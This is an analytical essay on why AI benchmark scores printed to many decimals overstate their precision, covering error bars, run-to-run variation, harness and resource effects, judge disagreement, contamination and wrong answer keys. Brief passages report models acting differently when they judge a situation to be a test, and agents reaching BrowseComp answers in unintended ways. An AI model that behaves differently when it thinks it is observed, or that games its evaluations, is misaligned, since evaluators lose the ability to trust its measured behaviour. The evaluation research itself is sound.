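Anthropic corrected a Claude Opus 4.6 score from 70.7% to 70.6%. The new figure records the test result more accurately, but it is hardly different as a measure of the model's ability, because a test would need more than 200,000 questions for a score near 70% to have a standard error as small as 0.1 percentage points.

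Other corrections change what a score refers to. According to the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, several charts had the wrong model name. The card had also said that Fable 5 did best on one test at "max effort", a setting for how much work the model puts in, when its best result came at "high effort". Such mistakes matter more than a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, and a reader could not have spotted them from the digits.

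Anthropic sometimes gives the uncertainty in words. A summary in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions answered from memory, the model's net accuracy was slightly below that of Mythos 5 but "within error bars". The phrase is a useful warning against ranking the two models by their last digits, although it doesn't give the width of the error bars.

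The company has used plain counts for small samples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November 2026 card on an exercise in which people worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. As a percentage, this would be 81.25%, which has four significant figures, but the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 93%. Readers can calculate that interval from the counts alone.

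Another result from the exercise shows how little a decimal can mean. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Under the significant-figures convention, "15" implies an interval one day wide, and "8.4" implies one a tenth of a day wide. The graders are unlikely to have been ten times less certain about the newer model, so someone either dropped the zero from 15.0 or rounded the two numbers differently.

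The November card also reports some results as whole percentages. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses one that measures how often models treat a situation as a test and let this affect a choice. An AI judge rates transcripts from 1 to 10, using evidence from tools that read a model's internal state. Anthropic reports the share rated 6 or higher, which was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Whole percentages suit a measure that depends on a judge's rating and on a cut-off that Anthropic could have set at 5 or 7, but they don't show whether the seven-point gap is larger than chance would produce.

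### One virology test, three layouts

Developers can report the same test in different ways. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find the fault in a laboratory procedure.

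Google DeepMind was the only developer to give labelled confidence intervals for this test, but it left out the human experts' scores that the other two included. So none of the three gave readers enough to judge both how precise a score was and whether it was high enough to worry about.

More decimals would not have supplied the missing information in either case. Reed and colleagues think developers could make some improvements simply by copying details such as the number of questions from a benchmark's original paper.

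OpenAI's result on the test also depended on the answer format. In its report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When the test's creators asked them to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Printing the tied scores to three more decimals would not have revealed this difference.

### Why one-standard-error bars look too short

An error bar on a chart is a line through a score that shows its uncertainty, but authors draw it at different lengths. Some extend it one standard error on either side of the score. For a large sample, this gives an interval that contains the true value in about 68% of repetitions. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so its bar is about twice as long for the same data.

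Suppose two models score 0.85 and 0.82 on separate tests of 1,000 questions each. Error bars of one standard error run from 0.839 to 0.861 for the first model and from 0.808 to 0.832 for the second, so they do not overlap. The 95% intervals are wide enough to overlap, running from 0.828 to 0.872 and from 0.796 to 0.844. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time.

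Neither kind of bar is fully reliable for comparing models by eye. If two scores have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 16% of the time, so a gap between these bars is by itself weak evidence of a real difference. If their 95% intervals just touch, the figure is about 0.6%, so the models may still differ when these intervals overlap slightly. Both kinds of bar also ignore the correlation between the models' results when they answered the same questions.

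Ian Arawjo found in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when AI developers draw error bars at all, they nearly always use standard errors. Google DeepMind, for instance, reported the accuracy of a mathematics system plus or minus one standard error. Developers often don't say on the chart what the bars represent. Anthropic labelled some of its recent error bars "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which Arawjo points out could mean either a standard error or a confidence interval.

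Anthropic's label "within problems" may mean that the program resamples only a model's repeated answers to each problem. If so, the error bars include run-to-run variation but leave out the sampling error from the choice of problems. With enough attempts at each problem, they would shrink almost to nothing, even on a test of only 20 problems.

An author checklist in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) addresses most of these ambiguities by having authors state what source of variation the error bars represent, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors may use bars of one standard error if they label them. That seems reasonable, since readers can then double them.

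### Leaderboards and time horizons

Leaderboards also vary in how they label uncertainty. Arawjo found that Scale AI gives a plus-or-minus figure, which it labels only as a "range" on its full leaderboard. Epoch AI, a research organisation, labelled its error bars as standard errors in only two views of its data.

Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, publishes confidence intervals, as does AlpacaEval, an automated test of how well models follow instructions. But *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) surveyed ten benchmarks and found that these two benchmarks' intervals include only the uncertainty from the choice of items. None of the ten separated out the effects of prompt wording or of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, so even a properly labelled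 interval can be too narrow.

The largest mismatch between digits and uncertainty comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR gives models tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to their successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

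For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate is written to the minute, but the interval is more than 18 hours wide, so even the number of hours is uncertain.

METR's interval extends about three hours below the estimate but more than fifteen hours above it, so no single plus-or-minus figure could describe it. The checklist in *Benchmark Health Index* warns authors that symmetrical bars around a lopsided estimate can include impossible values. A bar of fifteen hours on both sides would put the bottom of METR's range below zero.

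METR presents its uncertainty better than most. Its time-horizon chart was the only report Arawjo found that used 95% intervals as error bars. The bars are faint and easy to miss, but readers can see the exact interval by pointing at a model. Giving the horizon to the minute does little harm when the interval is next to it, but could mislead if someone repeats "4 hours 49 minutes" without the interval. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, a length at which a few minutes matter even less.

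### Do more digits go with more evidence?

If authors chose the number of decimal places to match the uncertainty, they would report more of them for larger tests. The table below compares four of OpenAI's results. Percentages are counted as decimals, so 85.8% (0.858) has three decimal places. The last column applies Astier and Wolak's test at an error rate of 0.05. Two of the sample sizes are estimates based on the pattern of the digits.

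| Result | Printed as | Sample | Standard error | Decimals printed | Decimals significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, XSTest | 0.976 | 250 (estimated) | 0.010 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol, biology jailbreaks | 85.8% | 400 (estimated) | 0.017 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 (larger model), SimpleQA | 0.55 | about 4,000 | 0.008 | 2 | 1 |
| Responses flagged as deceptive | 0.17% | 102,443 | 0.00013 | 4 | 3 |

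SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is ten times as large as the jailbreak set, but its score has one fewer decimal place. The deception figure has the largest sample and the most decimals, but OpenAI would probably have printed as many digits for a much smaller sample, because any rate below half a percent rounds to zero with fewer than three decimals.

The SimpleQA score and the deception rate stay within Astier and Wolak's looser rule, which allows one extra decimal, but the third decimals of the other two scores exceed it.

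In all these documents, the number of decimals depends mainly on the table's layout and the size of the value. It is a poor guide to uncertainty, even within a single document. In the o1 card, for example, neighbouring columns show results for the same test with different numbers of decimals.

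## Repeated runs: how far a score moves when nothing about the model changes

Researchers measure run-to-run variation by repeating a test many times while changing one thing at a time, such as the random choice of words, the hardware, the prompt, the limits on an agent's computer, or the grader. One percentage point is one unit in the second decimal of a score, and a tenth of a point is one unit in the third.

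### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program then uses those probabilities to pick one. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token. Above 0, it picks at random, and higher temperatures make less likely tokens come up more often. Each token depends on the text before it, so one different word early in an answer can lead to different reasoning and a different result.

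Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested small open models on mathematics, changing only the random seed, the number that initializes random sampling. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B averaged 52.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. On the 500 problems of MATH500, its standard deviation over three runs was only 0.3 points. MATH500 is longer, and the model got 94% of it right, so few answers could have changed between right and wrong from run to run.

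Agents have more opportunities to diverge between runs because they work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model ten times with every combination of two agent programs and two temperatures. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% with one program. Two runs at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

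Scores on a single task can vary greatly between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an office-software task worth 28 points, on which one agent scored from 0.000 to 0.679 over three runs, although the software started in the same state each time. The top score is 19 points out of 28. Each point is worth about 0.036, so the third decimal place represents differences much smaller than one point.

An average also doesn't show how often a model would succeed if it could try again. With the other agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. But Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. A tester who wants to rule out a dangerous capability should look at the at-least-once figure, because an attacker can keep trying.

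### Refusals that change with the seed

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1% of the requests changed label between seeds at temperature 0, and 23.6% did at temperature 1.

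Many of these changes cancel out in the overall score. At temperature 1, about 93% of Llama's responses had the most common label for their request. If the changes are independent across requests, they would give the overall refusal rate a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. The refusal rate can therefore stay steady even when the model sometimes answers individual requests that it refuses in other runs.

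Instability also varied with the subject of the request. By Larsen's measure, 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were.

### Rounding inside the computer

Part of the variation that remains at temperature 0 comes from rounding. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

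A model's calculations include a huge number of such sums. To save time, providers process several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the likeliest next word changes from "eggs" to "butter".

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always taking the most likely token. Accuracy varied across these combinations in BF16, a common number format that keeps two or three significant figures, but hardly varied in FP32, which keeps about seven.

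In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that near-ties between the leading tokens matter. They repeated the last step of the calculation in FP32 only when those tokens were close. On one type of processor, this raised the share of outputs that matched exactly between two number formats by 22 to 36 percentage points. With batches of eight or more, the benefit disappeared because errors from earlier in the calculation dominated.

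How much this changes a score depends on the length of the answers. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They read each answer from a single token. Changing the batch size, the number format or the type of processor gave standard deviations of about 0.5% to 0.6% of the score, or 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points for a score of 0.65. In the much longer SWE-bench runs, the standard deviation at temperature 0 was between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points, no smaller than at the usual temperatures, although variation in the agents' tools may have contributed.

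Hochlehnert and colleagues found larger gaps when they ran the same models on five computer clusters. Average scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Much of this difference may have been chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of about six points, an average of ten runs has a standard error of about two. The highest and lowest of five such averages would typically be four or five points apart even on identical hardware.

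Engineers can prevent the batch effect by fixing the order of the additions. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that this slows the system substantially, which may be why developers mostly reserve it for debugging and verification. Scores can also vary with the software that runs the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), which surveyed 200 such programs, calls this a previously undocumented source of variation.

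### Prompts and test software

Small changes to a prompt can also change the outcome of a near-tie. Many AI services insert the current date into the system prompt, a set of instructions that users usually don't see. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran nine models with every date in 2024, using questions whose answers don't depend on the date. Scores on the best and worst dates differed by an average of 2.5 points on multiple-choice tests and 7.75 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For one model, the GSM8K gap was 14.4 points. No date was consistently better than another.

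These gaps overstate the effect of an ordinary change of date, since the best and worst of about 365 results are usually about six standard deviations apart. A gap of 7.75 points therefore suggests a standard deviation of about 1.3. The researchers also seem to have used only 132 GSM8K questions, since eight of the nine gaps printed for that test are multiples of 1/132.

For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, changing the date gave a standard deviation of 0.78% of the score, or about half a point. Six wordings of the system prompt gave the same figure, and shuffling the answer options gave 0.75%.

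Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for a week. Its scores on GPQA, a science test, varied by up to 4 points between days, but two runs on the same day always gave identical scores. An evaluator who repeated the test on only one day would have found no variation.

The harness, the software that presents a task and passes the model's actions back, can affect a score far more than wording can. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its interactive puzzles, ARC-AGI-3. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says its harness changes two settings to match real use more closely. Both scores have three significant figures, but each describes the model together with its harness.

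OpenAI also notes on the launch page that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning that it reports the best result from several effort settings. Picking the best result raises a score even if the settings make no difference. If a model is equally good at five effort levels and its scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of the five will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that developers can quickly re-run tests under different conditions and that doing so helps their marketing.

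### Time and memory limits

A coding agent usually works in a container, an isolated environment with a fixed share of a computer's memory and processing power. If the agent exceeds the memory limit, the system shuts the container down and the task usually counts as a failure. On one statistics task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, some models begin by installing a large set of standard software. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory before the agent writes any of its solution. Other models avoid the problem by writing the mathematics from scratch.

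Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement of the recommended resources. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut crashes from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than noise, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, crashes fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. The extra memory made the test easier because agents could use methods that needed more memory than the lower limits allowed.

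On SWE-bench, Anthropic gave the model ten attempts at each of 227 problems. Running it with five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points, or about 35 more successes in 2,270 attempts. The company advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, choosing levels high enough not to affect the scores. They also gave every task an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

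Technical problems can also change which tasks count toward a score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. If a model solves 70.0% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### Automated graders

Two judge models may apply the same marking scheme differently. When Larsen had two models label the same 17,520 responses from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B counted 83.1% as refusals and Claude 3.5 Haiku counted 79.3%. With so many responses, chance cannot explain the 3.8-point gap, and more runs would not remove it.

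A judge can also be inconsistent with itself. At temperature 0, 81 of the requests to another model, Qwen 2.5, received more than one label, and the judge alone caused the variation in at least nine of those cases.

Differences between testing programs can be harder to interpret. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the model S1.1-7B three times on AIME 2024 with each of two programs, which differ in their prompts and in how they extract answers. The scores were 22.2% and 17.7%. Over 90 attempts, that is 20 right answers against 16, a difference that could easily be luck. (Sixteen out of 90 is 17.78%, so someone seems to have cut off the last digits instead of rounding.)

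### Ten runs of a 30-question test

Averaging repeated runs makes a score more precise. Over the ten runs on AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B got 157 of 300 answers right, or 52.3%. Single runs had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the average of ten has a standard error of 6.3/√10, or 2.0 points. The 95% interval runs from about 48% to 57%, using the slightly larger multiplier that suits ten runs.

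That interval estimates the model's average score on these 30 questions over unlimited runs. Even for that average, ten runs are too few to support the second decimal. By Astier and Wolak's test at an error rate of 0.05, supporting the second decimal takes about 110 runs, and the third about 11,000.

The uncertainty about other questions is larger. The variance of a single mark is 0.523 × 0.477, or about 0.249. Luck within questions accounts for 30 × 0.063², or 0.119, and differences between questions account for the remaining 0.130. Only the first part shrinks with more runs, which leads to these standard errors, in points:

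| What the evaluator wants to know | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on these 30 questions | 6.3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Performance on similar questions | 9.1 | 6.9 | 6.6 |

For similar questions, the 95% interval after ten runs is about 39% to 66%. Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the model ten times on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, where it averaged 39.0%. That is far below the interval from 48% to 57%, but at the edge of the wider one. The newer questions may be harder, or the model may have seen the older ones in training, and more runs would not distinguish between these explanations.

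Repeated runs are especially useful for comparing two models on the same questions. Pairing the models' answers by question cancels much of the variation between questions, but not the randomness in individual answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this randomness usually caused most of the remaining variation. On HumanEval, two models' scores typically have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the evaluator runs each model once and doesn't pair the answers. Pairing the answers or averaging over runs lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

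### Errors that repeat every time

Repeated runs do not reveal a systematic error, and the misconfiguration behind the September 2026 revision of Astra's HealthBench score may have been one. OpenAI's launch page gave Astra 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, the version of the test about helping clinicians. OpenAI's system card now gives 64.7%, which increases Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2. OpenAI doesn't explain what was misconfigured, but if the fault affected every run, more runs would have made the wrong score look more certain.

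The scoring rule changes this result more than the correction did. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, to offset the advantage graders give to long answers. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowers its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

Repeated runs also cannot establish that a test measures the right thing. A model could score 0.850 on every run of a multiple-choice virology test, yet the test could still be a poor guide to whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

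### The spread compared with the decimals

The table gives typical results from these experiments. A standard deviation measures the scatter of single results, and a gap is the difference between the results of two set-ups.

| Source of variation | Test | Measure | In units of the second decimal | In units of the third decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | AIME 2024, 30 questions | Standard deviation | 6.3 | 63 |
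| Random choice of words | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | Standard deviation | 0.7 to 1.5 | 7 to 15 |
| Rounding and tools, at temperature 0 | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | Standard deviation | 1.0 to 1.8 | 10 to 18 |
| Batch size, number format or processor | MMLU | Standard deviation | 0.3 to 0.4 | 3 to 4 |
| Prompt wording or date | MMLU | Standard deviation | 0.5 | 5 |
| Resource limits, strict or up to three times looser | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gap | Just under 2 | Just under 20 |
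| Resource limits, strict or none | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gap | 6 | 60 |
| Choice of judge | 876 harmful requests | Gap | 3.8 | 38 |

Most of these figures come from small open models, because outside researchers can't control the hardware that runs the leading models. The leading models' scores may vary by different amounts. Even the smallest spread in the table, from a test with one-token answers, is 0.003, which is enough to change the third decimal place.

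## Audits of the test questions: errors that more digits cannot show

Contamination is a systematic error, and so is a faulty answer key, which makes the grader mark right answers as wrong. Running the test more times or adding more questions will not remove these errors. An ordinary confidence interval leaves them out, because it is calculated as if every mark were correct and every question were new to the model.

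### When a quarter of the test has leaked

Suppose a share c of the questions has leaked into a model's training data. Let p be the model's score on the clean questions and q its score on the leaked ones. Its score on the whole test is then

observed score = (1 − c)p + cq

If a quarter of a test's questions have leaked, a model that gets every leaked question and 80% of the clean ones right scores 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.850. With 10,000 questions, the 95% interval is about 0.843 to 0.857, which excludes the 0.80 that the model would score on clean questions alone.

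A longer test makes the interval more misleading. With 100 questions, the interval would run from 0.78 to 0.92 and include the clean score of 0.80. With 200 questions, it would just exclude 0.80, and with 10,000, the clean score would be 14 standard errors below 0.85.

The inflation is the observed score minus p, or c(q − p). In this example, five leaked questions in a thousand add 0.001 to the score, and fifty add 0.01. Strong models have less to gain, and one that gets 98% of clean questions right can gain at most 0.02, even if the entire test has leaked.

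A reader can't calculate p from a published score because c and q are unknown. A score of 0.850 could also come from a model with a clean score of 0.70 on a test where half the questions have leaked. Auditors therefore try to estimate c or measure p directly.

### Searching the training data

The obvious way to estimate c is to search the training data for the questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a tool for searching very large text collections. Its search of DCLM-baseline, a collection of web text, marked as contaminated 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, 16.2% in its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and 32.6% in ARC-Challenge, a science test. A match shows that a model trained on this text could have seen the question, but not that it remembers the answer.

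Developers can search their own data for test questions and compare scores with and without the matches. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of compact models, gives differences of less than 2.5 points on most benchmarks, and several scores rose slightly after the cleaning. That is reassuring about those models, but 2.5 points is still 25 units in the third decimal place, and the comparison misses any overlap that the search does not find.

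Reworded copies are hard to detect. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for them in Olmo 3's public training data, searching a 1% sample of the data from the first stage of training and all the data from the later stages. Every problem in the programming test MBPP had at least one copy that set the same task in different words or code, and so did 76% of the problems in CodeForces. They tried the filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Olmo's developers have described, and none removed more than 6.5% of these copies. They also found at least 49.5% of the logic test ZebraLogic word for word in one of Olmo's training sets, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

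Spiesberger and colleagues then trained three small models on 10,000 examples each, including 500 reworded copies of questions from one half of a reasoning test, MuSR. On the other half, which had no copies in the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without any copies. The formula c(q − p) holds only if a leak leaves scores on the other questions unchanged. If the leak also raises those scores, the inflation is larger, and an auditor who just drops the leaked questions will miss part of it.

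Copies of a single test made up 5% of the examples in the experiment, which is a large share. With Olmo, part of the gap also arose because the comparison model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during training. So the 10 or 11 points are better evidence that the effect exists than of its usual size.

### Looking for traces in the answers

Sometimes a model's answers show that test questions leaked into its training data. Anthropic noticed this with Claude Opus 4.5 on an AIME problem. The model's working ended in the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it gave the problem's correct answer, 237. The company then found reworded AIME questions and official solutions in the training data, even though it had tried to filter them out.

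Three months later, Anthropic reported a score of 99.79% for Claude Opus 4.6 on AIME 2025 and warned that contamination may have inflated it. The score has four significant figures, but nobody knows the size of its main error. It also doesn't match the description of five runs. Five runs of a 30-question test produce 150 answers, so the two highest possible scores are 99.33% and 100%. A score of 99.79% fits 479 right answers out of 480, which would take 16 runs.

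Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They showed each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the answers. In one HumanEval problem it reproduced the misspelling "examble". It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of the science test OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

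Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores with every recited question marked wrong, which amounts to setting q to zero. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and the model dropped from first to last among the four. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points.

Marking every recited question wrong penalizes ERNIE more than it corrects the score, since ERNIE might have solved many of those questions anyway. A fairer estimate can be made from the published figures. On GSM8K, ERNIE scored 91.21% normally and 17.21% with the recited questions marked wrong. It did not recite 19.9% of the questions, so it must have got about 86% of those right to score 17.21%. It got about 92% of the recited questions right. By this estimate, the leak added about 5 points to the GSM8K score, much less than the 74-point drop suggests. On OpenBookQA, the same calculation gives about 97% for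 the questions ERNIE did not recite and 99% for those it did. The true inflation may be larger, because a model can have seen a question without reciting it.

Assistants and agents also show signs of leaks. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, one task asks for a piece of four-part choral music but doesn't specify the range of each voice. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its output included the four ranges that the hidden tests check. In normal attempts, its output contained apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

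*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test in which models had to fill in a missing option of a multiple-choice question. The exact wording of a wrong option is hard to deduce, so success suggests that the model memorized the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded more often on public benchmarks than on newly written ones.

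### Fresh questions and cutoff dates

Auditors can measure p directly by writing new questions of the same kind. The best-known example is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), for which people wrote 1,205 problems to match GSM8K. Human solvers found the two sets about equally hard. The worst-affected models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

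Even in a careful audit of this size, the difference between a model's scores on the two sets has a standard error of about 1.6 points if the model scores around 80%. The audit could detect an inflation of five points but not one point, so it couldn't confirm the second decimal of a score, let alone the third.

A 2026 benchmark, MaxxBench, takes programming tasks that models may already know and changes the requirements or the starting code. On 89 such tasks, Qin and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop may come from the changes making the tasks harder, rather than from leaks. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found a clear case of this in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. Rewording the questions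 lowered the scores of even uncontaminated models by about 21 points, so Xiao and Cheng measured each model's drop against that of an uncontaminated one.

Another approach compares scores on questions published before and after a model's training data ended. The newer questions can't have been in that data, so a sharp fall in scores on them suggests contamination. But the newer questions may just be harder, which could explain the gap between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 in the repeated runs described earlier.

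Auditors can also compare models older than a benchmark with newer ones. Xiao and Cheng tried this and found it unreliable. In a dataset of 12 models, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to rule out exposure to the questions. In a set of 69 models, two ways of combining the same GSM8K results gave effects in opposite directions. Newer models have had more chance to see the questions, but they are also more capable, and the data couldn't separate the two explanations.

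### Three questions in BrowseComp

A model with web access can also come across the answers during the test. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require searching the web. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected two of Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores after an improved check found answers that the model had reached in unintended ways.

One score was for a single agent. The new check found three more such answers, and Anthropic marked them wrong without repeating the test, so the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The other score was for a group of agents working together, for which the check found 11 such answers. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and ran those questions again. The agents still got eight of them right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

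The choice of method changed the score more than the correction did. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong in the second case too, the score would have dropped to 85.94%.

The same check led to larger corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. A similar check changed Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions.

| Result | First printed | Corrected | Right answers lost | Change, in points | Standard error, in points |
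|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 3 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | 0.71 | 1.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 7 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| Opus 4.6, Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% | 3 | 0.12 | 1.0 |

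The Opus corrections on BrowseComp change the score by 24 units in the last printed decimal place but only about a quarter of the standard error, so they hardly change the estimate of Opus's ability. The number of cases also depends on how hard the company looks, and it might find more if it improves the check again.

The two decimals do help check the arithmetic. For Sonnet's group of agents, Anthropic says that 5 of 11 answers remained right when it repeated the questions. Losing six answers would give a score of 82.15%, but the printed 82.07% corresponds to a loss of seven.

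### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key usually lower a good model's score. If a share w of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 1 − w, because its answers to those questions don't match the key. With 15% of the key wrong, that model scores 0.850.

A higher score would then be suspicious, because a model can exceed the ceiling only by giving some of the key's wrong answers. It might have made the same mistake as the key's author, perhaps, or memorised the key. On a multiple-choice test, weak models also sometimes match a wrong key, so a faulty key can raise their scores by a few points while lowering the scores of strong models.

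Key errors can hide a real difference between models. The airline section of τ²-bench has agents handle customer-service requests under a company's rules. One rule forbids changes to the cheapest tickets. Claude Opus 4.5 found legal ways around it, such as upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flight. The scoring rules expected a refusal, so the model lost points. Anthropic corrected this and other faults and tested three models again:

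| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were 0.1 points apart on the original tasks and 10.4 points apart on the corrected ones. Sonnet 4.5 also went from seven points ahead of Opus 4.1 to slightly behind it. The corrections came from the developer whose newest model gained the most, although the company submitted them for inclusion in the benchmark. A footnote in the same document gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9% instead of 70.1%, a difference of 2.2 points in scores printed to the nearest 0.1.

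Scoring formulas can also contain errors. In GraphWalks, a test of tracing connections through a long text, the right answer was often an empty list. Anthropic found that the suggested formula scores a correct empty list as zero, and changed the formula to give full marks.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

For a year and a half, developers used SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of programming ability. In each of its 500 tasks, a model must fix a fault in real software, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to screen out bad ones.

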